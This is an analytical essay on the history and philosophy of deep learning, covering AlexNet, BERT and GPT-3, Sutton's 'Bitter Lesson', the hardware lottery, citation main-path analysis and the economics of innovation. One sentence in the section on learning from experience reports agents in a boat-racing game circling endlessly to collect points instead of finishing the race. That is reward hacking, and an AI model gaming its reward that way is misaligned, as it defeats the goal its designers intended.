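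BERT was unusually easy to copy because Google released the code and the trained parameters. Its followers could start from Google's trained network, whereas AlexNet's followers mostly trained their own. Devlin and colleagues left entries that used BERT as a component out of their table of GLUE results, so rivals were already building on it when they compiled the table.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, dropped the second, task-specific stage of training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could answer questions, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level without training for those tasks. OpenAI initially withheld the full model for fear of misuse, so others could copy the approach but not the model itself.

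Several companies adopted the transformer for language models and built them at larger sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, traces their growth from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and then 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about ten times as many as the largest model before it. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it used GPT-2's architecture with a change to the attention pattern and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

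Users could show GPT-3 what they wanted by including examples in their input. A user might write a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and let the model continue the text. OpenAI's researchers called this few-shot learning and typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples. The model's parameters don't change, so the "learning" lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input. Across 42 benchmarks, performance without examples improved with model size, but performance with several examples improved faster.

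The case for GPT-3 as an exemplar rests on its main result, that trend across sizes, rather than on winning a contest. Much of the copying concerned how to use such a model. By January 2023 there was enough research on in-context learning to fill a survey. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) cites attempts to explain why the method works and ways of training models to be better at it. Researchers also extended the method. In chain-of-thought prompting, from 2022, the examples include the intermediate steps of a solution, which helps the model with problems in mathematics and logic. Researchers could do all this without building another GPT-3, which few groups could have afforded.

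### One paradigm refined, or two?

Between 2012 and 2020, the approach that researchers copied changed from training a deep network on a large labelled dataset to training one large model on text and reusing it. Lappin (2025), in *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI*, describes a single revolution in two phases. The first includes convolutional and recurrent networks, and the second begins with transformers, which keep the same architecture across many tasks.

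One could reasonably go further and call these two separate paradigms. Developers no longer needed a large labelled dataset for each task, which had been one of the main limits on what they could build. They also had less reason to design a special network for each problem. People began to judge a model by how many tasks it could do with little or no further training, rather than by how well it did a single task, as with ImageNet entries. Of the four signs of a paradigm change, the dimensions of performance clearly shifted, and the model artifact and the search heuristics shifted to some extent.

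But the supposed break is hard to date. The transformer was first trained on labelled pairs, as in the old paradigm, and the practice of reusing trained networks began before transformers. ImageNet's official results for 2014 show that several object-detection teams started from networks that had already learned to classify images. Devlin and colleagues mention this practice as a precedent and also cite earlier work on pretraining with text. If a new paradigm began in 2017 or 2018, reuse, one of its two main ingredients, was already present in the old one.

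The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also fits the two-paradigm view poorly. Learning from examples in the prompt looks like the sharpest break in how people use these systems, but it became much more effective when OpenAI's researchers made a network of nearly the same design much larger. One would expect this from progress along a trajectory, even if the result surprised people.

The knowledge base changed least. A researcher who understood AlexNet would have had to learn about attention and tokens, but not a new account of how a network learns. "One paradigm refined" therefore seems the better description, with BERT and the GPT models as later exemplars within it. The new source of training data was still a large change. People had to label ImageNet's images, but language models could be trained to predict words already in the text, so researchers could build training sets far larger than ImageNet's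 labellers could have produced.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who knows that large language models became dominant can pick out the systems that led to them and call those the exemplars. Neural networks had already succeeded with speech and handwriting before 2012. According to the AlexNet paper, the best error on a standard set of handwritten digits was below 0.3%, close to human performance. AlexNet was also not the only large network trained on ImageNet pictures in 2012. LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* begins its account with another, from Stanford and Google, which used 16 million images in 20,000 categories.

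This account starts with AlexNet because it persuaded most vision researchers to give up hand-designed features. The earlier handwriting result didn't do that, though it was a real achievement and belongs in any history of neural networks. AlexNet's result was hard to dismiss because its rivals in the contest had trained on the same images and faced the same test. In 2014, the contest's organisers were already calling 2012 a turning point, years before large language models could have influenced their judgement.

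This is a better defence of AlexNet than of the whole list. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues described recurrent networks as "firmly established" in language modelling and translation. Someone making the same list in 2016 would surely have included one, with good evidence that others had copied it. Recurrent networks are missing from the list because people later moved on from them, which is the kind of selection the objection is about.

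The list therefore supports only a narrow claim, that after 2012, and again after 2017 and 2018, researchers who had been working in other ways took up particular designs and training methods and built on them. The evidence is what they entered in contests, which components they used and which models they enlarged, and it does not depend on how smoothly the error fell. The list is poor evidence that researchers were bound to end up with large pretrained transformers, or that they always copied whatever scaled best.

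## What rule guides the search for better systems?

Engineers seldom write down the heuristics they work by, but deep learning has a written one. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a wide margin. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. His essay is only a few pages long and contains no new data, but in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it perhaps the most influential essay in the history of AI.

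### Sutton's argument

Sutton notes that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them will stay constant. If it did, the obvious way to improve a program would be to add what people know about the task. But much more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and the methods that can use it then have the advantage.

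He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible continuations on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they objected that people don't play by brute force. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers first used human knowledge to reduce the search, and succeeded only when they combined large-scale search with learning. Their programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

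In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, and did far more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation. Sutton's last example is computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones, as they did in the ImageNet contest.

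Sutton offers three reasons why built-in knowledge would hold a program back, rather than just matter less as computers improve. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time to work on using computation, they become attached to their approach, and the knowledge they add complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the time allowed. Suppose a general method needs $k$ times as much computation to match a program with human knowledge built in. If affordable computation doubles every $T$ years, and the hand-built program gains nothing from it, the general method catches up after

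$$t = T\log_2 k$$

years. A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, so it closes in 10 years if each doubling takes one year and in 20 if each takes two. These numbers are only an illustration, and the assumption about the hand-built program is generous to Sutton. Even so, a researcher with a three-year grant could accept his whole argument and still be right to build knowledge in.

### What to do and what to avoid

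Sutton's essay contains both of Lakatos's kinds of heuristic. The positive advice is to work on methods that keep improving as computation grows, and Sutton names search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit. The negative advice is to stop building in human ideas about things like space, objects and symmetry, and to build in only the means of discovering them.

GPT-3 is an example of the positive advice. To improve on GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers could have added rules of grammar or a database of facts. Instead, they kept nearly the same design and gave it more than a hundred times as many parameters.

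The clearest example of the negative advice is AlphaZero, a program Google DeepMind developed in 2017 to play chess, Go and other games. DeepMind could have trained it on records of expert play but instead had it learn only from games against itself. In the interview with Patel, Sutton attributes AlphaZero's improvement over the earlier AlphaGo to this decision.

Neither team was necessarily following Sutton. AlphaZero came two years before his essay, and the AlexNet researchers had already suggested in 2012 that better results would come from waiting for faster processors. Sutton put into words what part of the field already did. He also complained that the field as a whole had not learned the lesson and was still making the same mistakes. This fits poorly with Dosi's exclusion effect, in which engineers are blind to the alternatives, because Sutton's readers could see the alternatives and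 kept being tempted by them.

### Is the lesson true?

Four successes chosen in hindsight are weak evidence for a general law. A fair test would list the problems before anyone knew which methods would win, and would count the cases where general methods used a great deal of computation and failed. Data is also easy to get in Sutton's examples. A chess program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won, and people can collect photographs and speech recordings in bulk. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the lesson has kept working but asks how wide a range of problems it suits.

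The lesson is also hard to refute. Sutton grants that human knowledge "always helps in the short term", so he could dismiss any success it brings as short-term. To make the lesson testable, he would need to say when that advantage should end, and the closest he comes is "slightly longer than a typical research project".

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* about a week after the essay appeared. His best objection concerns convolution, the sliding grids of weights that AlexNet used. Convolution works because an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, and people designed the network with this in mind. According to Brooks, a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

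Brooks argues that deep learning shifts human effort to other tasks rather than removing it. People choose the network's design and training procedure, and collect and label the data. One vision network misread a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do that, because people know that stop signs are red. Researchers could give the network a way to recognise colours under different lighting, or they could collect enough labelled pictures for it to learn the same thing. Brooks counts both as building knowledge in, and calls counting only one "sleight of hand".

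A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right. In the commenter's view, learned image features had outperformed hand-designed ones, but people still had to choose constraints that would rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Sutton's text supports this compromise, perhaps unintentionally. He writes that modern vision networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances, then lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. But the invariance behind convolution is a symmetry, so his ban can't be absolute.

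A weaker rule fits the history better. When two designs compete, researchers should prefer the one that will gain more from additional data and computation, even if it is worse today. Convolution builds in one fact about images and leaves the rest to training. Attention assumes even less, since any token may affect any other. People designed both, but both left more to learning than the methods they replaced. Under the weaker rule, human designers still have plenty to do, and they can use it to choose which designs to pursue.

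Brooks also attacked the premise of cheap computation, citing computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year towards twenty. A twenty-year doubling time would turn the ten-year wait in the calculation above into 200 years. Developers can avoid this for a time by buying more chips, which is partly how they built large language models. But progress then depends on someone's willingness to pay, and Brooks was already complaining that the cost had put such research beyond most university departments.

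### The hardware lottery

Chips do some operations much faster than others, but Sutton writes as if computation were a uniform resource that any suitable method can use. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including convolutional networks and backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter contributes to the error. But the ordinary processors of the time passed data to and from memory through a single channel, which made them poorly suited to the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics processors, which chipmakers had developed for video games and films, turned out to be much better at them. In 2012 a Google team used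 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two conventional cores and four graphics processors.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker suspects this helped keep rule-based AI popular for so long.

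The same mechanism can now work against alternatives to standard neural networks. Capsule networks, for example, aim to make vision systems better at handling rotated objects and the arrangement of parts in a whole. Hooker reports that they run reasonably well on conventional processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new chip typically cost 30 to 80 million dollars and took two or three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred operations they knew customers would still want. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which could keep their lead over text diffusion, a different way of generating text, because the hardware suits them better.

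Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on different chips, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to establish. The word "lottery" fits neural-network researchers, who were lucky that people wanted better video games, better than it fits the transformer's designers, who deliberately replaced recurrence with operations that could run in parallel. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware, and cites Kuhn's observation that the reigning paradigm influences which new tools people develop.

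The hardware lottery both helps and complicates Dosi's theory. It explains how a field can neglect whole families of ideas without anyone deciding to, because an unusual design looks bad in its first experiment and its inventor moves on. But it also means a researcher may choose a transformer because it runs fast, without having any opinion about Sutton's rule. Dosi counts a field's materials as part of its paradigm, so chips belong in the account, but people who use the same chips don't necessarily share a belief about scaling.

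### Hooker's case against scaling

Hooker has since turned from chips to scaling, asking in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger is always better. In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she answers that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach summarises her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker finds the same trend in two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models.

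These comparisons are good evidence against judging a model by its number of parameters. They are weaker evidence against using more computation, because training a small model on a great deal of text can still take a lot of computation. The models also come from different years, and the later developers' better methods and data would have helped them build a better large model too.

Hooker now has a commercial stake in the argument. She co-founded Adaption Labs, which aims to build cheaper models that adapt to each task. In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Kahn (2026) reports her view that the standard architecture is reaching saturation. She also told Kahn that computation brings a much better return when a model is answering than during pretraining. Sutton's rule doesn't settle this disagreement about where to use computation, because search, one of the two methods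 he recommends, does much of its computation while a program is choosing a move.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify making language models larger. When Patel asked him about this in 2025, Sutton gave a more mixed answer than the interview's billing, which says he thinks language models are "a dead end". He agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the knowledge-based methods that lose in his essay.

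David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They add that imitating people can't produce discoveries that people haven't made. They propose that programs act in the world over long periods and learn from what happens. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. The supply of data would then grow as the program improved.

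Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. Experience can therefore produce far more data than humans supply, though in this case it built on human proofs.

Patel suggested in reply that a language model could supply a reasonable first attempt at a problem, and that developers could then train the model by trial and error. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because people become locked into it. His paper with Silver is more accommodating. It says that the move to experience may already have begun with language models, and cites their training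 on mathematics as an example.

Silver and Sutton's own history includes a case that fits the lesson poorly. They recall that reinforcement learning had mastered many games by playing them, and that AlphaZero kept improving with larger networks and more experience. But these methods did not carry over to open-ended problems without a precise reward, and researchers largely abandoned them for models trained on human text. So for several years, the approach that used more human knowledge won. Sutton can reply that this is the short-term advantage he described, and he may turn out to be right. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one seventy-year period and needn't hold for the next seventy.

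Learning without human data may also be undesirable. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the news site Transformer that language models absorb roughly normal human values from their training text (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). A program that learned only from rewards would have no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs controlling boats in a racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race.

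### Do researchers follow it?

The influence of an essay is poor evidence of what people do at work. Researchers certainly did not agree on scaling in 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that they widely regarded GPT-3 as a waste of computation for modest gains. Gwern had argued for scaling early and has some reason to remember the opposition as foolish, but the recollection still suggests that OpenAI was following a rule that many others rejected.

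By 2026 the position had changed. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026), a practitioner's account, calls the idea that bigger models with more compute get better "the foundation of the entire AI industry", but warns that making it work is harder than people assume. The publication *Transformer* reports that most leading researchers expect more data and computation to keep improving the best models in the near future. The companies scaling up their models are also looking for other ways to improve them. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

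Opinion surveys can mislead us about researchers' search heuristic, the rule they use to decide what to try next. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, asked researchers whether scaling up current methods would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Someone may be sure that scaling will never produce general intelligence and still begin each project by asking for more computation. It would be better to ask researchers what they tried first the last time they needed to improve a model, and what they never considered.

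The rival research programmes suggest roughly which approaches the field still avoids. Transformer describes new companies that are betting against language models, including Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and AI researcher Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. Each of these two raised more than a billion dollars and plans to use large learning systems. Unreasonable Labs, which wants to combine language models with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, raised $13.5 million. We would expect this difference in funding if people took Sutton's warning against built-in knowledge seriously even after giving up on scaling language models. But funding reflects the choices of investors rather than researchers, and one small company is weak evidence of what a whole field avoids.

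## Do citation networks show the same path?

The usual list of landmark systems, from AlexNet to GPT-3, may partly reflect hindsight. Citations offer a partial check. Researchers usually cite the work they build on, so the papers in a field form a network, and main-path analysis searches that network for the most heavily used chain of citations. If the chain for deep learning ran through the familiar landmarks, the list would have some support besides researchers' recollections.

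### How the method works

Suppose a network has seven papers, A to G. C cites A and B, D cites B, E cites C and D, F cites E, and G cites D and E. An arrow runs from each paper to every paper that cites it, the direction in which knowledge presumably moved. A and B are sources because they cite no other paper in the network, and F and G are sinks because no paper in the network cites them. Seven routes lead from a source to a sink: A-C-E-F, A-C-E-G, B-C-E-F, B-C-E-G, B-D-E-F, B-D-E-G and B-D-G.

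The next step is to count how many of these routes use each link. This number is the link's search path count. In a large network there are far too many routes to list, but one can get the same number by multiplication. For a link from paper $u$ to paper $v$,

$$w(u,v) = s(u)\,t(v),$$

where $s(u)$ is the number of routes from the sources to $u$ and $t(v)$ is the number of routes from $v$ to the sinks.

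| Link | Routes that reach its start | Routes onward from its end | Search path count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to D | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C to E | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D to E | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D to G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E to F | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| E to G | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last step is to choose a path. A local search starts with the heaviest first link, B to D, and then takes the heaviest link out of each paper it reaches. It continues to E and then to F or G, for a total of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. A global search compares the totals of whole routes and finds four tied for the highest, all running through C and E. One of them is A-C-E-F, with 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The local search misses the heaviest link in the network, C to E, because it can't get back to C after choosing D.

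According to Martinelli, the path with the highest total is rarely unique in practice, and the tied paths mostly share their middle sections and differ at the ends. Here D drops out of the history because its best route scored 8 instead of 9.

### From DNA to fuel cells

Hummon and Doreian introduced the method in *Connectivity in a Citation Network* (1989), using a local search and slightly different ways of counting. They tried it on 40 milestones in DNA research between 1820 and 1962. Their ten-step main path begins with Friedrich Miescher's 1871 paper on nucleic acid, passes through work by Oswald Avery's group in 1944 and Watson and Crick in 1953, and ends with Nirenberg and Matthaei's work of 1961–62. All three ways of counting gave the same path, and searches that began at most other papers soon joined it.

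This success is less striking than it looks because the 40 milestones came from a history of the subject by Isaac Asimov, who had already left out most of what led nowhere. The path also omits Gregor Mendel, who is essential to any history of genetics, because his work belongs to a small group of papers with no citation link to the rest of the network.

The economist Bart Verspagen connected the method to Dosi's theory by treating the main path through a set of patents as a technological trajectory. In *Mapping Technological Trajectories as Patent Citation Networks* (2005; journal version 2007), he argued that earlier quantitative methods had revealed little about the engineering side of trajectories. He applied Hummon and Doreian's method to fuel cells, which produce electricity from a chemical reaction, but modified it to find the path with the highest total and to repeat the search for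 each year, using only the patents granted or filed by then. Martinelli reports that Verspagen then examined the patents on these paths and could identify lines of work that rose or declined, such as metal-air batteries.

The yearly repetition makes this something like a test of Dosi's theory. If engineers build on one another's work in a steady direction, each year's path should mostly extend the last one rather than jump to unrelated patents. But Verspagen assumed that technology develops along ordered paths and wanted a way to map them, so his study is better evidence that one can measure trajectories than that they exist.

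Fontana, Nuvolari and Verspagen (2008) made a more demanding comparison in a later paper with the same main title, *Mapping Technological Trajectories as Patent Citation Networks*. They used the engineering and industry literature to identify the milestone inventions in Ethernet, a standard for connecting computers in a local network. The clusters of patents on the main paths included the most significant patents related to those milestones. The same people wrote the history and ran the analysis, but they had at least two kinds of evidence to compare.

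A single path can still leave out other trajectories. Zhong and Verspagen (2016), in *The role of technological trajectories in catching-up based development*, give the example of steam power, one paradigm with several trajectories. Engines for pumping water out of mines became large and fuel-efficient, while railway engines became small and ran at higher pressure. Deep learning could likewise have separate trajectories for images and language, and a search for the heaviest path might follow only the one with the larger literature.

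### A path without a paradigm

Any citation network with at least one citation and no loops has a heaviest route, or main path. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence that researchers share an outlook. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) makes the weaker claim that the key documents of any self-contained field can be expected to contain at least one main path.

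Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, ran the method on artificial networks and found paths close to the straight line between the start and the end. They count this in the method's favour, because a straight line is the most direct route for information. The result also means that a tidy path can come from a network's geometry alone, with no researchers or ideas behind it.

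They then compared several kinds of path in more than twenty real networks. Main-path analysis did no better than looking for the chain with the most links. Any single path also left out many papers of similar importance, so they recommend taking every paper on any of the longest chains. In the example above, six of the seven routes have three links, and those six together pass through all seven papers, including D. By this standard, a main path that skipped BERT would be poor evidence that BERT didn't matter.

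Price and Evans cite many studies in which main paths seem to capture real flows of knowledge, but they warn that researchers are less likely to publish failures. They also think it is impossible to prove that the method captures innovation trajectories, because citations leave out social and institutional influences.

*Social networks as normal science* found six main-path structures in the first 12 volumes of the journal *Social Networks*. The most important one concerned the analysis of roles and ran through all 12 volumes. The structures reached across much of the network, kept to a coherent subject and advanced in small steps, a pattern the article compared with Kuhn's normal science. A network could lack all of these features, so finding them is better evidence of a shared outlook than finding a path. Martinelli goes further and reads the patents on the path to see whether engineers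 are still solving problems in the same way.

Main-path analysis also involves hindsight, because a link's weight depends on papers published later. Suppose two new papers, H and I, cite only D. The search path count of the link from B to D rises from 3 to 5, and the route B-D-E-F now scores 10. It overtakes the routes through C, which still score 9, although nothing about the original seven papers has changed.

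Verspagen's yearly method is one way to deal with this. One could build the citation network of neural-network papers as it stood at the end of 2016, before the transformer, and find its main path, which would probably include recurrent networks. If they disappeared from the path for 2020, that would show how much the later success of transformers had changed the apparent history of the field.

### The trouble with machine learning's references

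Patents suit this method fairly well because, as Martinelli points out, applicants have to describe the background to an invention and the earlier work it builds on. Machine-learning researchers have no comparable legal duty, and their publishing habits cause further problems.

Many deep learning researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review and often revised. Two groups can each add a reference to the other's preprint, creating a loop, but the usual way of counting routes requires a network without loops. Hummon and Doreian had only one such pair, from 1956, and deleted one of the two citations. Deleting citations is harder to justify in a field where revisions are routine. In *Main path analysis on cyclic citation networks*, Jiang, Zhu and Chen discuss the problems with an existing way of converting such a network into one without loops, and propose an alternative.

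Survey papers distort the weights. If a survey cites 200 papers in the network, at least 200 routes run into it, and all of them continue to every paper that cites the survey. A main path may therefore pass through a survey instead of the papers that introduced the systems it describes. *Extracting the evolutionary backbone of scientific domains* addresses part of this problem by using language models to classify why each paper cites another. One version of its network keeps citations to work that a paper uses or extends, and another drops citations that only provide background.

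Missing references are harder to correct for. Few of the ImageNet teams that adopted deep networks listed AlexNet among their key references. Main-path analysis handles this better than a simple citation count, because a team that cites R-CNN is still linked indirectly to AlexNet. But it can't recover an influence that nobody recorded, and companies may not publish how they built their best models. A path made from papers will favour laboratories that publish, and it may stop at the last system whose makers described it in detail.

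The result also depends on which papers go into the network. Martinelli notes that her method ignores citations to anything outside the sample, so the choice of sample determines where paths can begin and end. A study of papers from 2012 onward would make AlexNet a source no matter what earlier work it cited. A study limited to language might trace GPT-3 back through attention and recurrent translators without including AlexNet. The right papers are also hard to find when the vocabulary is new. In *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025), Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues report that a year after the release of ChatGPT, the bibliographic database OpenAlex still lacked terms for many of the techniques behind language models.

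### Maps made from words

Partly for these reasons, some researchers map machine learning through the wording of its papers instead. Sternfeld and colleagues used language models to extract short subject-relation-object statements about technologies from 278,625 preprints and 9,793 American patent applications, nearly all from 2018 to 2024. They looked for technologies that papers increasingly mention together, as a sign that once-separate fields were coming to share a technical base. They report that their method picks up both established and emerging combinations. Such a map can include influences that no one cited, but two techniques may appear together even if neither led to the other.

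The result in Bin Ramli's *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (2026) is easier to compare with the landmarks. He turned 20,000 preprint abstracts and 10,000 patent records into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sorted them into eight topics, and measured how far the average text in each topic moved between the earlier and later years. Large language models moved the most, scoring 0.332 on a scale where 0 means no change in direction. Statistical machine learning scored 0.012. The characteristic terms for language models changed from BERT and how to fine-tune it, up to 2021, to in-context learning, instructions and prompts after that.

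This agrees with the usual order of BERT before GPT-3. But 2021 is the midpoint of the data, so it doesn't date the change. Bin Ramli calls the change a paradigm shift, but vocabulary can't establish that, since researchers can write about prompts and still look first to larger models for improvement. The patents and preprints in the sample may also be unrepresentative, since patents on neural-network layers peak about eight years before preprints on the same topic.

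Neither map follows citations, so neither can show whether the heaviest citation chain runs from AlexNet through the transformer to GPT-3. At most, the maps support the later part of the list. They show what researchers wrote about, which may differ from the work those researchers built on.

### Has AI research narrowed?

If deep learning had Dosi's exclusion effect and made researchers ignore the alternatives, AI research should have become less varied as deep learning spread. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). According to the OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, they identified about 100,000 AI articles among 1.8 million from the preprint repository arXiv and used the abstracts to measure the variety of topics.

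Variety in AI research grew from the late 2000s, levelled off in the mid-2010s and then began to decline, even though the number of papers was rising so fast that 60% of the AI articles dated from after 2018. Klinger and colleagues attribute the change to a growing concentration on a few influential topics related to deep learning. The timing fits the spread of deep networks through the ImageNet contest.

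Companies contributed to this. By 2020, a fifth of the AI papers had at least one author from a private company. Company research covered fewer topics than university research, even after adjusting for the number of papers, and leaned towards deep learning that needs a lot of computation. Other researchers also cited it more, even after controlling for topic. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, covered a narrower range of topics than their size would suggest, and companies collaborated most often with universities like these.

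A technology can have a wide range of uses even as its research topics narrow. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, in *Deep learning, deep change?*, found that deep learning spread quickly into new research fields and had an impact there. They also found that the places leading this research changed a lot at first and then stabilized, which may leave less room for newcomers. This resembles the pattern Damioli and colleagues expected of firms.

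The narrowing is some of the better evidence that deep learning crowded out other approaches, but it doesn't show that researchers had become blind to them. The OECD essay suggests other causes. One is the hardware lottery, and another is that each group that adopted deep learning gave others a reason to produce compatible tools. Researchers in a race to publish may also choose the method that brings results soonest, even if they believe another would be better in the long run. The essay also acknowledges that concentration may have made research more efficient by keeping people from spending years on unproductive ideas.

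## Did scientific advance or demand drive the rise of deep learning?

Companies helped to narrow AI research around deep learning, so perhaps they and their customers also chose it initially. Economists have two standard accounts of how a technology starts. In the science-push account, researchers make a discovery, engineers turn it into a product, and firms then look for buyers. In the demand-pull account, firms start from buyers' needs and direct research towards whatever they expect to sell.

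If customers chose deep learning over its rivals, a change in what they want could end the paradigm. If they only paid for its growth, a fall in sales would slow the trajectory, but researchers would still have the same networks and the same ideas about how to improve them.

### What counts as demand?

The best-known evidence for demand-pull comes from the economist Jacob Schmookler, who in the 1960s compared patents with sales. Dosi and Nelson report that he found patenting rose and fell with a product's sales, after a short lag. As cars and tractors replaced horses in the early twentieth century, inventors filed more patents on motor vehicles and fewer on horseshoes. Later studies of individual firms concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation.

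Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed several of these later studies and judged them seriously flawed. Most defined demand so broadly that it included influences other than demand, and the studies asked such different questions that their findings didn't support a single conclusion. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand matters but objected to studying it without also studying supply.

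Economists define demand as a relation between price and quantity. Let $D(p)$ be the amount people would buy at price $p$. If an invention cuts the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$, sales rise from $D(p_0)$ to $D(p_1)$, although $D$ itself has not changed. Someone who looked only at sales would mistake the effect of a cheaper production method for growth in demand. "Need" is an even vaguer term. People wanted instant translation long before 2006, so that wish can't explain why Google Translate adopted neural networks in 2016 rather than 2006.

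In 1982, Dosi similarly argued that demand-pull theories treat technical progress as a choice among existing options without explaining where those options come from. He also objected that extreme science-push theories assume causes run only from science to technology to the economy, which leaves no room for costs and markets to influence which discoveries people develop.

The science-push account is also wrong about some of the history. Dosi and Nelson point out that engineers built practical steam engines before scientists had a theory of heat engines, and that aeroplanes flew a few decades before applied scientists proved they could. Similarly, universities supplied deep learning methods that worked, with only a partial theory of why.

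### Dosi's synthesis

In Dosi's alternative, science supplies several candidate paradigms, and economic and institutional forces, such as expected profits and the priorities of public agencies, then select among them. Once a paradigm is established, demand steers progress within it. Dosi offered no model for predicting which candidate would be selected.

Dosi and Nelson cite some support for this in a 1994 review by the economist Christopher Freeman. He concluded that most innovations described as demand-led were fairly minor steps along existing trajectories. Schmookler's pattern did not hold in the early stages of synthetic materials, drugs, dyes and robotics.

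A theory that includes science, markets and institutions can explain almost any history after the fact. But evidence could disprove the claim that a trajectory should stay the same under different prices. Dosi and colleagues extend this claim, as a rough approximation, to market inducements in general. It would count against the theory if deep learning researchers had adopted a new way of building systems whenever a new group of customers appeared.

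Dosi and Nelson distinguish several ways demand can still influence a technology. It can draw inventors to a bottleneck, which the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called a focusing device. For example, users of nineteenth-century machine tools wanted them to cut faster. Higher speeds put more stress on the blades and made them hotter, so inventors developed new blade materials and worked on cooling. Demand can also move money and people from one technology to another. And it can affect which inventions succeed without changing what anyone researches, because firms adopt a new technique only if it costs less than the old one at current prices.

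### Before 2012: little market and many gamers

If demand had driven research on neural networks, that research should have grown and shrunk with sales, as patents did in Schmookler's data, but for decades there were few sales. Fanti, Guarascio and Moggi (2022), in *From Heron of Alexandria to Amazon’s Alexa*, describe early AI as a scientific field that universities and research laboratories developed mostly without commercial aims. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network for recognising images, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with US Navy funding. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which governments and private donors support, funded a programme under Geoffrey Hinton, later one of AlexNet's creators. The programme kept neural-network researchers in contact when much of the field had lost interest.

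Public funders can have a use in mind, and a navy has obvious uses for image recognition. But the Navy was paying for research, not buying networks at a market price. Counting every sponsor's hopes as demand would repeat the mistake that Mowery and Rosenberg criticised.

Businesses started to buy AI in the 1980s, which is when Fanti and colleagues say the AI industry began. Large companies adopted expert systems, which apply rules that people have written. So the first sizeable commercial demand for AI favoured one of deep learning's rivals.

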